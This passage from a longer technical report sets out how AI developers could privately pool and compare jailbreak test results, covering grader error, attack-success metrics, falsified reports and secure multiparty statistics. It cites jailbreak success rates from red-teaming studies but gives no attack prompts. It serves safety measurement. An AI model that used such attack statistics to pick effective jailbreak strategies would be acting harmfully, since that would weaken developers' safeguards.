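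Even with an agreed definition, someone has to apply it to thousands of answers, and that is usually another language model, the grader. If the true break rate is *p*, and the grader catches a share *t* of real breaks and wrongly flags a share *f* of refusals, the recorded rate is

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

A's true rate is 4%. With a grader that catches 90% of real breaks, A would record:

| Refusals wrongly flagged | Real breaks caught | False alarms | Recorded rate |
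|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 of 40 | 19 of 960 | 5.5% |
| 0.5% | 36 of 40 | 5 of 960 | 4.1% |

Since A's model refuses 24 prompts for every one that breaks it, a grader's false alarm rate affects the measured break rate much more than its miss rate does. The 4.1% is close to the true rate only because the false alarms happen to cancel the misses, and about nine rows are still wrong. If two developers had the same true rate but each used a different one of these two graders, their reported rates would differ by 1.4 points from grading alone.

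Using the same grader for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models both break 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader makes different kinds of error on the two models, one appears to break 46% of the time and the other 60%. The paper also cites a real case in which two graders often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful.

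Grading errors also distort overlap counts, in a direction that is hard to predict. Suppose both A and B use the grader that wrongly flags 2% of refusals. If its errors on the two models are unrelated, the overlap falls from 25 to about 22. If it makes errors on the same prompts for both models, the overlap rises to about 42. Sharing a grader makes rates easier to compare, but it can make the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

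### How wrong graders are

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers and instructions. The share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three of the graders, all small models, caused most of the spread by labelling harmful answers as evasive when they were written as fiction or a history lesson. On a second set of 900 answers, one of these models found no compliant answers, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time because most answers were clear refusals that both recognised. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a grader can find rare failures.

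Without those three graders, the highest rate was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. The written instructions also affected the results. Decisions made after the first round of grading, such as how to classify an answer that explains how to prevent the crime in question, changed the share of answers that one grader counted as non-refusals by 16 percentage points.

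*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy on attacked models was often close to chance. One grader's accuracy on plain harmful requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another. The human labellers saw only answers that a separate automated grader had flagged as harmful. These were unusually hard cases, so accuracy would be higher over a whole column of mostly plain refusals. A majority vote would not fix these errors, because on some types of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

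Maple and colleagues checked their grader against human labels and published the result, which few do. The grader missed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, where the overall violation rate under attack was 18.65%. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe answers would produce a rate of 37.9% even if no model ever failed. The grader must therefore have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labelled set. A developer that used the published error rates to correct a violation rate of 18.65% would get a negative number.

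### Correcting for the grader

In principle the correction is simple. Solving the formula above for *p* gives

*p* = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

and (5.52% − 2%) / 0.88 is 4.0%. To estimate *t* and *f*, A needs people to label some of its model's answers, and the uncertainty in those estimates has to go into the interval, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. If A has labels for 100 real breaks and 500 refusals from earlier tests, its 95% interval is about 1.9% to 6.1%. With perfect grading it would be 2.8% to 5.2%.

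Each developer needs to label a sample of its own model's answers, which it can do in private. Labelling one model's answers and using the same correction for everyone would cost less, but that correction can be wrong for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which one grader's *t* − *f* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A correction shared between the models reversed their order in one comparison, with an interval that suggested high confidence. The test measured knowledge, but the argument doesn't depend on the subject.

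The developers can also correct the overlap before they compute anything jointly. A replaces each 1 in its column with (1 − *f*)/(*t* − *f*) and each 0 with −*f*/(*t* − *f*), here 1.11 and −0.02, and B does the same with its own error rates. If they multiply the two columns row by row and add up the products, the total equals the true overlap on average. This fails if the graders tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, and the developers would have to compare labelled answers to find out whether they do.

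The pooled analysis would contain the same false alarms and misses, so private computation does not cause them. Agreement between the private and pooled results shows only that the arithmetic is right.

### How many tries

Developers must also agree on how many times to try each prompt. If each try has an independent 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten tries works is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. A developer that tries each prompt once and a developer that tries each prompt ten times would report very different rates for equally safe models.

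Developers cannot convert between a single-try success rate and a ten-try success rate afterwards. If 4% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, ten tries still give 4%. The ten-try rate depends on how the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt, which a single try per prompt does not show.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in published research. One study reported that its attack succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older method. But the older method got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and counted as a success if the most promising answer worked. Under that rule, a request with a 1% chance per answer would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova's team also sent Llama 2 harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best jailbreak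 in an earlier comparison had scored 88% with about 50 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that attack success rates are comparable when two conditions hold. First, the rates must estimate the same thing, which means using the same kinds of request, the same attacker resources and the same rule for combining tries. Second, each model's measurements must be accurate enough. Developers who agree on a protocol can meet the first condition exactly. To meet the second, they have to check their graders separately on each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

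More tries also mean more chances for a false alarm. With a grader that wrongly flags 2% of refusals, a model that always refuses would appear to fail on 18% of prompts after ten independent tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison in which an attack that tries each request up to 10,000 times looked the most successful but was the least successful after correction for false alarms.

### False reports

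So far the developers have made only honest mistakes, but a developer can also deliberately enter a false column, because secure computation hides the inputs without checking them. Google warns of this in its documentation for Private Join and Compute and advises users to consider whether any party has an incentive to lie.

AI developers have several reasons to submit false data. If the result ranks the models, each developer gains by changing some of its 1s, which mark failures, to 0s. If the only output is an average, all the developers share the benefit of a lower figure, but a developer may still not want to create a record of its failures that investigators can demand. A developer may also make up a whole column to save the cost of testing and still receive the result.

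A developer loses no information by lying. Suppose A enters 20 breaks instead of 40. The average falls from 5.0% to 4.3%, but A can still subtract its 20 from the total to get the true combined figure for B and C. If A picked the 20 deleted breaks at random, its overlap with B would also fall by about half, from 25 to 12 or 13, and B would have no way to tell that any were missing.

Given the spread that Bin Safi found between graders, a developer could lower its rate a great deal without lying outright, just by choosing a lenient grader. Fixing the grader and its instructions in advance removes most of this freedom but requires some negotiation.

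Commitments are the technical remedy with the least overhead. Before the computation, each developer publishes a hash of every entry in its column, so it cannot change an entry later without detection. Because every entry is 0 or 1, anyone could hash both values and see which one matches, a weakness that Bricman points out for yes-or-no answers. The developer therefore has to add a long random string to each entry before hashing it. A commitment does not prove that the entry was true, or that the developer used the committed column in the computation. Proving the latter takes heavier cryptography. Ion and colleagues decided against protocols that remain secure when parties cheat because of the extra overhead, mostly in communication. But they were planning about a thousand runs a day, and much more overhead per run could be acceptable for a safety statistic computed a few times a year.

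Spot checks test whether the entries are true. If A has hidden 20 of its 40 breaks, its column contains 980 zeros, of which 20 are false. An auditor who checks 100 of the zeros at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry, and 200 checks raise the chance to 99%. If A has hidden only five breaks, 100 checks have just a 42% chance of finding one. Checking zeros reveals little, since an honest developer would be showing the auditor refusals. Reliable evidence is hard to get because A could doctor its logs, and an attack that works only occasionally will probably fail when the auditor reruns the prompt. Spot checks are therefore good at finding hidden breaks that are easy to repeat, which are also the more serious ones.

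With an outside grader, developers do not score their own models' answers. MLCommons keeps its grader's models and instructions secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it. But developers must share the answers with an outside grader, including the harmful ones they most want to keep private, and the grader still cannot verify that the answers came from the right model.

Attested runs, in which agreed code runs the prompts inside an enclave and signs the results, are meant to close that last gap. Huang and colleagues showed that one party in vertical machine learning could tamper with its data and cut the accuracy of the joint predictions by an average of 34%, then designed such a check to detect this. Hashes confirm that the enclave has loaded the right data and model. Because enclaves are slow, the check repeats only a random sample of the computations. With an overhead of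 0.56%, it has a 99.99% chance of detecting a party that tampers with more than 5.4% of them. Developer A could halve its reported jailbreak rate by altering only 2% of its rows, so a safety test would need a larger sample for the same assurance. The developer would also have to run its model on special hardware and show separately that customers get the same model with the same safeguards.

Ban lists are harder to check than test results because nobody can rerun a ban. An auditor could read a sample of case files to see whether the bans were justified, but those files contain real users' conversations. Finding people a developer left off its list would mean searching the accounts it did not ban, a much larger and more intrusive job. For misuse rates, the developers would therefore have to rely mainly on contracts and on having little to gain from lying. This favours publishing a joint total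 over a ranking, which would give each developer more to gain from lying.

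## Computing overlap counts and tests without showing the columns

Once A, B and C have lined up their prompts and agreed on what counts as a break, they can get every count they need by adding numbers that different developers hold and multiplying one developer's column by another's, row by row. Adding privately is easy, but multiplying privately requires either an outside helper or encryption.

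### Adding the totals

The running total described earlier needs one refinement. Suppose A's random number is 9,975 and A adds its 40 breaks. B receives 10,015. If B knows that A picks numbers below 10,000, it can tell that A has at least 16 breaks. To prevent this, the developers keep only the remainder after division by 10,000:

1. A adds 40 to 9,975 and sends B the remainder, 15.
2. B adds 60 and sends 75 to C.
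3. C adds 50 and sends 125 to A.
4. A subtracts 9,975, adds 10,000 because the result is negative, and announces 150.

B is equally likely to see any number from 0 to 9,999 whatever A's total is, so B learns nothing about that total from seeing 15. Computing the sum takes three sequential messages and an announcement.

With three developers, A and C can always collude to work out B's 60 by subtracting their own totals from the published 150. Four or more developers can protect their totals by secret sharing, which splits a number into random parts that reveal it only when combined. In a group of three, for example, A might split its 40 into 3,812, 9,407 and 6,821, which add up to 20,040 and leave a remainder of 40 when divided by 10,000. A keeps one part and sends one to each of the others, who do the same with their totals. Each developer then adds up the parts it holds and announces the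 result. The sum of the announced numbers, divided by 10,000, leaves the grand total as its remainder. A developer's total stays hidden unless all the others collude.

### Multiplying with secret sharing

The overlap count for A and B is the inner product of their columns: multiply the two entries in each row, then add up the 1,000 products. Van Daalen (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Vertically Partitioned Federated Learning*, describes a protocol by Du and Zhan in which a helper hands out random numbers but never sees any data. For a single row, it can run on single digits if everyone keeps only the remainder after division by 10. Take prompt 2, where both A and B have a 1:

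1. The helper picks a random mask for each developer, 7 for A and 4 for B. The product of the masks is 28, which leaves 8. The helper splits the 8 at random into 5 for A and 3 for B.
2. A adds its mask to its entry and sends 8 to B. B does the same and sends 5 to A.
3. B picks a random number, 6. It multiplies A's 8 by its own entry, 1, adds the 3 from the helper, subtracts the 6 and sends the result, 5, to A.
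4. A subtracts its mask times B's masked entry, 7 × 5, and adds the 5 from the helper. The result is −25, which becomes 5 after adding 30. A sends this to B.
5. B adds back its 6 and gets 11, which leaves 1, the correct product.

With *a* and *b* for the entries and *r* and *s* for the masks, the steps amount to

(*a* + *r*)*b* − *r*(*b* + *s*) + *rs* = *ab*.

The helper has to supply *rs*, in two parts, because only it knows both masks. The 8 that B sees in step 2 is equally likely to be a 1 with a mask of 7 or a 0 with a mask of 8.

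For the full columns, the helper sends 1,000 masks to each developer, and A and B swap 1,000 masked entries. From step 3 on, each adds over all the rows and sends one number. They also need to allow remainders of more than one digit, for example by dividing by 10,000. B gets 25 and tells A, and neither sees the product for any single prompt. The helper can send its two messages in advance. After that, the computation takes three rounds: the swap, B's number and A's reply.

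The columns stay private only if the helper keeps the masks secret. If it gives A's masks to B, B can subtract them and read A's whole column. Van Daalen suggests giving the parties joint custody of the helper's server, with the right to audit it and a veto over its hardware and software. A party that contributes no data to a calculation can also act as the helper, so C could do it for A and B. This would save money, but C is also a rival and could expose either one by colluding with the other.

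### Multiplying under encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted, makes the helper unnecessary. Sato, Kikuchi and Sakuma (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Protocol for Epidemiology in Effect of Radiation*, wanted to compare a register of radiation workers with lists of deaths or cancer cases held elsewhere. One of the protocols they use relies on a type of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. For A and B, it would work as follows:

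1. A creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key for decrypting. It sends B the public key.
2. A encrypts each of its 1,000 entries and sends them to B.
3. B multiplies together the encrypted entries for the 60 prompts that broke its own model. Of these, 25 encrypt a 1 and 35 encrypt a 0, so the product encrypts 25. B subtracts a random number, still under encryption, and sends back the result.
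4. A decrypts it and has 25 minus B's random number. When the two put their parts together, they get 25.

A toy version of one such scheme, Paillier's, shows why step 3 works. With a key built from the primes 3 and 5, the numbers 38 and 88 both encrypt 1. Their product, 3,344, leaves a remainder of 194 when divided by 225. To decrypt 194, A raises it to the fourth power and divides by 225 again, which leaves a remainder of 121. A then subtracts 1 and divides by 15 to get 8. Multiplying by 4 gives 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15, and 2 is the sum of the two encrypted 1s. Each number needs many possible encryptions, because otherwise B could encrypt 0 and 1 and compare the results with A's entries.

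A can send its first two messages together, so one exchange is enough before the developers combine their parts. A's column is safe only as long as nobody can break the encryption, which may matter years later if B keeps a copy of the encrypted column.

B has to trust A to encrypt only 0s and 1s. A dishonest A could enter 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on down the rows, and the binary digits of the sum would be B's column. A 2,048-bit key has room for all 1,000 rows in one run. B can limit the leak by making A reveal its part first and stopping if the sum is above 1,000, but A could still learn B's results on about nine prompts per run. To rule this out, A would have to prove cryptographically that every entry is a 0 or a 1, which adds computation.

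Sato and colleagues report a speed of about 10 records a second for this protocol, so 1,000 prompts would have taken under two minutes on their 2011 set-up. Hashed matching, the method described earlier for accounts, ran at about 360 records a second. It also suits ban lists better because it covers only the people on them, while an inner product needs the rows lined up beforehand and has to include everyone who might be on a list.

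### Testing two models

The overlap of 25, the totals of 40 and 60 and the number of prompts fill in the whole two-by-two table:

| | Breaks B | Does not break B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaks A** | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| **Does not break A** | 35 | 925 | 960 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If A and B are willing to see these counts, they need no more cryptography. They can use an ordinary computer to run any test that uses the table, and the result will exactly match that of the pooled analysis.

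The chi-square test of association is for finding out whether the two models' failures are related. It compares the table with the one that independent failures would produce:

χ² = *n*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)],

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are now the four counts, 25, 15, 35 and 925. The result is 1,000 × 22,600² / (40 × 960 × 60 × 940), or about 236. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when an expected count is below about 5, and independence would put only 2.4 prompts in the top left cell. Fisher's exact test, which uses the same four counts, still gives a p-value below 10⁻²².

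The failures are related, as their covariance already showed. A's model breaks on 42% of the prompts that break B's and on 1.6% of the rest. The strength of the relationship is more useful than the p-value. Dividing the chi-square of 236 by the 1,000 prompts and taking the square root gives the same correlation as before, 0.49. These results don't show which model is safer, since two models with identical break rates could produce an equally large chi-square.

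McNemar's test is for comparing the rates. It uses only the prompts on which the models differ, 35 that break only B's and 15 that break only A's. If the two models had the same true rate, these 50 prompts should split about evenly. The statistic is

(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0,

with a p-value of about 0.005, compared with about 0.04 for the unpaired test.

In terms of the totals and the overlap, the formula is (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40 − 2 × 25). Two developers can therefore use their totals to check in advance whether the overlap could change their conclusion. For A and B, the statistic is between 4.0 with no overlap and 20 with the largest possible overlap, so it is always above 3.84. For A and C, with totals of 40 and 50, it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10, so they need the joint computation. Their actual overlap of 20 gives a statistic of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.16, which is not good evidence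 that their rates differ.

### Testing three models

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to any number of models. It is for testing whether they all have the same rate. For *k* developers it can be written as

Q = (*k* − 1)(*kS* − *T*²) / [(*k* − 1)*T* − 2*O*],

where *T* is the total number of breaks, *S* is the sum of the squares of the developers' totals and *O* is the sum of the overlap counts. In the example, *T* is 150, *S* is 40² + 60² + 50² = 7,700 and *O* is 75:

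Q = 2 × (23,100 − 22,500) / (300 − 150) = 8.0.

The degrees of freedom determine how large Q must be to be significant, and they are one fewer than the number of models. With three models there are two degrees of freedom, so a Q of 8.0 has a p-value of about 0.018. McNemar's test also gave 8.0 for A and B, but its p-value was smaller because two rates have fewer ways to differ by chance than three.

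A significant Q shows that at least one rate differs from the others, but not which. To find out, the developers can run McNemar's test on each pair, which gives 8.0 for A and B and 2.0 for each of the other pairs. The difference between A and B remains significant even when its p-value is tripled to allow for three comparisons. All these p-values would be too small if some of the prompts were variants of one template.

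The developers can compute *Q* without announcing their individual totals or overlaps. Each squares its own total, and they use the secure sum to get *T* and *S*. For *O*, each pair runs the inner product but leaves the result in two parts, and the developers add up all the parts with another secure sum. In this example, *T* and *S* still reveal the three totals, but not whose they are, because 40, 50 and 60 are the only three whole numbers that add up to 150 and whose squares add up to 7,700.

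### Counting prompts that break every model

Q does not require the number of prompts that break all three models. Developers who want that number, 15 in the example, have to multiply three columns together. Van Daalen extends Du and Zhan's protocol to do this. The helper gives masks to A, B and C, and each sends its masked column to the other two. Multiplying the masked columns leaves some unwanted terms, such as A's column times B's and C's masks. The helper knows both masks, so it can remove this term by running a two-party inner product with A. This step needs a second helper because the first now has its own data to protect.

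The number of smaller problems grows very quickly as developers join. Solving them all takes 30 messages with three developers, 224 with four and about a million with seven. Van Daalen tested the protocol on a laptop with two to five parties and 100 to 10,000 records. Run times rose steeply with the number of parties, to on the order of ten seconds, but the number of records made little difference. All the parties ran on the same machine, so the times exclude network delays.

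To save on helpers, van Daalen suggests a shortcut in which the helper simply sends A the product of B's and C's masks in each row. The reasoning is that a product of random numbers is itself random and so cannot leak anything. For columns of 0s and 1s this is wrong. Suppose B's entry is 1 with a mask of 7, and C's is 0 with a mask of 4. A has already received the masked entries, 8 and 4, and now receives 28. There are only four possibilities:

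| B's entry | C's entry | Product of the masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 × 3 = 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 × 3 = 21 |

Only one of them gives 28, so A learns both entries and can do the same for nearly every other row. Developers who run this protocol on pass/fail results should add the second helper. Van Daalen notes that Goethals and colleagues found privacy flaws in several older inner product protocols.

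### Running a test without revealing the overlap

Even the overlap count may sometimes be too sensitive to share. For this situation, Sato and colleagues also designed a test of whether the number of deaths among radiation workers differs from the number expected, using (*observed* − *expected*)² / *expected*. Both numbers stay split between the two parties throughout. The last step uses secure function evaluation, a general technique for computing an agreed function on hidden inputs, and the parties learn only the test result.

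This technique is slow at some kinds of arithmetic. *Privacy-Preserving Hypothesis Testing for the Analysis of Epidemiological Medical Data* (Kikuchi, Sato and Sakuma, 2014) identifies products and square roots as the bottleneck and tests a more efficient scheme in a trial implementation. Inverse square roots are also the hard step in *PP-STAT* (2025), which computes correlations and other statistics on encrypted data.

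For McNemar's test, developers who are willing to publish their totals can avoid the difficult arithmetic. With totals of 40 and 50, the statistic for A and C is 100 / (90 − 2*o*), where *o* is their overlap. It exceeds 3.84 only if *o* is at least 32. A and C can keep *o* split into two parts and run a secure comparison that reveals only whether it reaches 32. Their actual overlap is 20, so they would learn only that it is below 32 and that their rates therefore do not differ significantly.

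### Published protocols

The review by Domingue and colleagues lists no protocol for McNemar's test or Cochran's Q. *Rmind* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2014), a general tool for secure statistics, includes t-tests, chi-square tests, Wilcoxon tests and linear regression, but neither of these. The gap matters little, since both tests can be computed from the totals and overlaps with ordinary arithmetic.

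Another published test, the sign test, is the same as the exact version of McNemar's test when the columns contain only 0s and 1s. It counts how often each party's value is higher than the other's, drops the ties and checks whether the split is more uneven than coin flips would likely produce. Here the split is 35 to 15, which gives a p-value of about 0.007.

Liu and Zhang published two protocols for the sign test. Their 2010 protocol needs no third party and hides the data among noise items, and adding more noise gives more protection. In *A Cryptographic Solution to Privacy-Preserving Two-Party Sign Test Computation* (2011), they acknowledge that noise may not be enough when individual records are highly sensitive, so they use homomorphic encryption and an online third party instead. In *Achieving Privacy Preserving Distributed Statistical Computation* (2012), Liu programmed both protocols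 in MATLAB, compared them with an ideal trusted third party, and judged the encrypted one more secure.

For pass/fail results, a single inner product gives the same information as the sign test protocols with less work. The protocols would be more useful if each developer recorded the share of ten attempts that succeeded, because an inner product of those shares doesn't show which developer's share is higher. They also have a better privacy analysis than most, since both papers are among the four in Domingue and colleagues' review that consider what a party could learn from all the messages together. The security analysis of Kikuchi and colleagues' chi-square protocol covers each operation only separately.

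The same is true of the most efficient of these protocols, which Annamalai, Jin and Aung (2022) present in *Communication-Efficient Secure Federated Statistical Tests from Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption*. It covers the chi-square test and Welch's t-test. Each party creates its own secret key, and together they create one public key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires every party, whereas A holds the only key in the protocol above. Domingue and colleagues class the method as two-party, although more than two parties could share a key this way.

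Welch's t-test compares the average of a variable between two groups without assuming that the groups have equal variances. One developer's column can define the groups and another's can supply the values. For example, B's results could divide the prompts into those that break its model and those that don't, and A could supply the severity of its model's failure on each prompt. The test would show whether the prompts that break B's model also tend to cause worse failures in A's. The developers could compute it from the group sizes and the inner products of B's column with A's scores and with the squares of those scores. If A uses its 0s and 1s instead of severity scores, the statistic is about 6.2, which again confirms that the failures are related.

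Annamalai and colleagues report that their method needed about a hundredth of the communication of equivalent secret-sharing protocols and ran up to 10 times faster. These advantages come from large tables. The chi-square benchmarks in Annamalai and colleagues ranged from 90 cells, for the cap colour and odour of mushrooms, to 574 cells, for occupation and native country in census data:

| Cells in the table | Communication, secret sharing ÷ encryption | Run time, secret sharing ÷ encryption |
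|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 44 | 2.4 |
| 574 | 253 | 13.8 |

The resources needed for secret sharing rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of cells, while those needed for encryption hardly change. If this pattern held down to the four-cell table for A and B, secret sharing would be about ten times faster than encryption but would still need nearly twice the communication. Based on these benchmarks, secret sharing, the simpler technique, is therefore the better choice for pass/fail results wherever the developers can agree on a helper.

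Encryption that supports division usually works with approximate numbers, so its accuracy needs checking. OpenFHE (2025), an open-source encryption project, reports no overall loss of accuracy in encrypted chi-square tests on genetic data. It gives a time of 5.6 hours for 500,000 tests on 100,000 people, compared with 193 hours for earlier work with multiparty computation. These data were not split by column, but the figures suggest that computing time would not be an obstacle for the few dozen tests that AI developers might want. *HEaaN-STAT* (2024) builds tables of counts from encrypted data hundreds to thousands of times faster than a 2017 method, and businesses have used it on real data.

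Many "federated" tests are designed for a horizontal partition, so developers looking for ready-made software should check how it expects the data to be split. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (Hahn, Zajak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether two variables are related. The parties can hold different sets of variables, but at least one party must hold both variables being tested. The test can't be used here because no developer has both A's column and B's.

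## Regression when each developer holds different variables

The chi-square test and McNemar's test compare two columns at a time. Regression estimates how one variable relates to another while holding other variables fixed. In a vertical partition, these variables can belong to different developers.

Suppose B has a classifier that scores prompts for likely misuse, and C has sorted the 1,000 shared prompts into two types of attack, X and Y. A wants to know whether prompts that score high on B's classifier break its own model more often than other prompts of the same type. If they do, A might improve its safeguards with a similar classifier. In a pooled file, the results would be:

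| Prompts | Number | Breaks of A's model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, type X | 100 | 15 | 15.0% |
| Low score, type X | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| High score, type Y | 100 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Low score, type Y | 700 | 12 | 1.7% |

Across all attack types, A's model breaks on 9% of the high-scoring prompts and 2.75% of the rest. The chi-square is 16.3, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But half of the high-scoring prompts are type X, compared with one in eight of the others, and type X is much more effective against A's model. The gap is 6.25 percentage points overall, but only 5.0 and 1.3 within the two types. Regression combines the two within-type comparisons into one estimate with an interval. It also works with ten types of attack, or with a score that takes any value from 0 to 1, where a table like this would have too many rows to be useful.

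### Linear regression

The simplest model adds a fixed amount to the break rate for a high score and another for type X:

break rate = β₀ + β₁ × (high score) + β₂ × (type X).

To estimate β₁, the developers need only totals and overlap counts. There are 40 breaks, 200 high scores and 200 prompts of type X. The overlaps are 18 for breaks and high scores, 25 for breaks and type X, and 100 for high scores and type X. Subtracting the overlaps expected under independence leaves 10, 17 and 60. The same subtraction for a column with itself gives 200 − 40 = 160, for both the scores and the types. The estimate is then

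β₁ = (160 × 10 − 60 × 17) / (160² − 60²) = 0.026,

so a high score goes with 2.6 more breaks per 100 prompts of the same type. Type X adds 9.6.

With more variables, the formula becomes β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where *y* is A's column and *X* holds the explanatory variables and a column of 1s. The entries of XᵀX and Xᵀy are inner products (cross-products) of pairs of columns. Standard errors come from the same numbers. In the example, the standard error of β₁ is 1.6 points and the interval runs from −0.6 to 5.8, which includes 0, so the data no longer clearly show that the score matters.

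The inner product protocols described earlier can supply all of these cross-products. Karr, Lin and colleagues (2009), in *Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Vertically Partitioned Data Using Secure Matrix Products*, offer an alternative that needs neither a helper nor encryption. It can be followed on four prompts. A's column is 1, 1, 0, 0 and B's scores are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1:

1. A picks some columns whose inner product with its own is zero, here (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each divided by √2 to give it length 1. It sends them to B.
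2. B removes from its scores everything that lies along those columns. In this case that means replacing each pair of scores with its average, so B sends back 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.
3. A multiplies this by its own column and gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which equals the true cross-product, 0.9 + 0.3.

The answer is exact because B removed only parts that A's column would have multiplied by zero. However, A learns two averages of B's scores, and B learns that A's results for prompts 1 and 2 match, as do those for prompts 3 and 4. That reveals a lot about a column of 0s and 1s. Karr and colleagues designed the method for statistical agencies, whose variables take many values. For jailbreak results, the masked or encrypted inner product is the better choice.

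Once the developers have the full table of cross-products, they can run a regression on any subset of the variables without exchanging anything more. This also allows analyses that a developer may not have intended, so Karr and colleagues suggest computing only the part of the table that the agreed regression needs. The table also supports ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, and stepwise selection of variables. To check how well the model fits, each developer can compute its part of the predicted values, and the developers can combine the parts by secure sum. Developer A then compares the predictions with its actual results.

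Every pair of developers must compute the matrix product separately, so each developer reveals more information as others join. Snoke, Brick and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Accurate Models Across Private Partitioned Data*, avoid this by never computing the cross-products. A central party proposes values for the averages and covariances of all the variables. The data holders calculate how probable their combined data would be under those values, adding noise to every number they exchange, and the noise cancels only in the final total. The central party then adjusts the values until the total stops rising. Under the method's assumptions, the estimates are identical to those from pooled data. The method covers structural equation models as well as regression, but it treats the data as normally distributed, which suits test scores better than 0s and 1s.

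In practice, private linear regression matches regression on pooled data to about the precision of the computer's arithmetic. *Utilizing Data From Various Partners In A Distributed Manner* (Her, Vilk and colleagues, 2018) tested it for Sentinel, the US drug regulator's safety monitoring network. On simulated surgery data with 21 explanatory variables, no coefficient differed from its pooled-data value by more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

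Even when the result matches the pooled analysis, the model may not suit the data. Linear regression's usual standard errors assume that results vary equally around every prediction, but a 15% chance of a break produces more variation than a 2% chance. Allowing for this raises the standard error in the example from 1.6 to 2.0 points and widens the interval to between −1.4 and 6.6. The adjusted standard error is also harder to compute privately because it requires multiplying A's squared errors, B's columns and C's columns together. A linear model can also predict a negative break rate. Statisticians therefore usually prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes.

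### Why logistic regression is harder

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a break. If *p* is the chance of a break, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ × (high score) + β₂ × (type X).

In the example, β₁ is 0.50. Raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.64. For prompts of the same type, a high score multiplies the odds of a break by 1.64. The 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.80 to 3.4 and includes 1, so the score may make no difference. Ignoring the type of attack would have given an odds ratio of 3.5.

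Overlap counts are still enough here. The best-fitting model is the one whose predicted number of breaks matches the actual number in total (40), among high-scoring prompts (18) and among prompts of type X (25). To calculate the predictions, the developers need to know how many prompts have each combination of score and type, which follows from the overlap of 100 between B's and C's columns. They do not need a three-way count. For any question with two yes-or-no explanatory variables, developers should use the methods for overlap counts before trying anything more elaborate.

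This shortcut becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and counting them all means multiplying up to ten columns together. If B uses its actual scores instead of "high" and "low", nearly every prompt has its own combination, so the table of counts would be almost the same as the data. The cross-products are always enough to estimate a linear regression, but no fixed set of totals is enough for logistic regression with continuous variables, as *Federated mixed effects logistic regression based on one-time shared summary statistics* (2024) explains.

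The standard way to fit a logistic regression is to run a weighted linear regression repeatedly. van Kesteren, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Generalized Linear Models using Distributed Block Coordinate Descent*, write each round as

β(new) = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWz,

where *z* is an adjusted version of the outcome and *W* holds a weight for each prompt. The weight is *p*(1 − *p*), calculated with the latest estimates. A high-scoring prompt of type X has a predicted break rate of 15.2% and a weight of 0.129. For a high-scoring prompt of type Y, the rate is 2.8% and the weight 0.027. B cannot tell which weight applies because it doesn't know the type, and C cannot tell because it doesn't know the score. The weights also change in every round, so the developers can't compute the cross-products once and reuse them.

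### Methods that exchange messages every round

One solution is to repeat the secure computation in each round. Slavkovic, Nardi and Tibbits proposed this in 2007, using secure sums for the predictions and secure matrix products for the weighted cross-products. *VALORIS* describes it as the only earlier method for this problem that leaves all raw data with its holders, but criticizes the number of messages it requires and the unresolved questions about what those messages leak.

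Van Kesteren and colleagues use a simpler scheme in which the parties take turns. It is easiest to see with the linear model. B fits A's breaks using its scores alone and gets 6.25 points. It sends C its predicted value for each prompt. C subtracts these from the breaks, fits what is left using the type of attack, and sends its own predictions back. B subtracts those and fits again. B's estimate changes as follows:

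| B's turn | Estimated effect of a high score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.65 |
| Pooled analysis | 2.64 |

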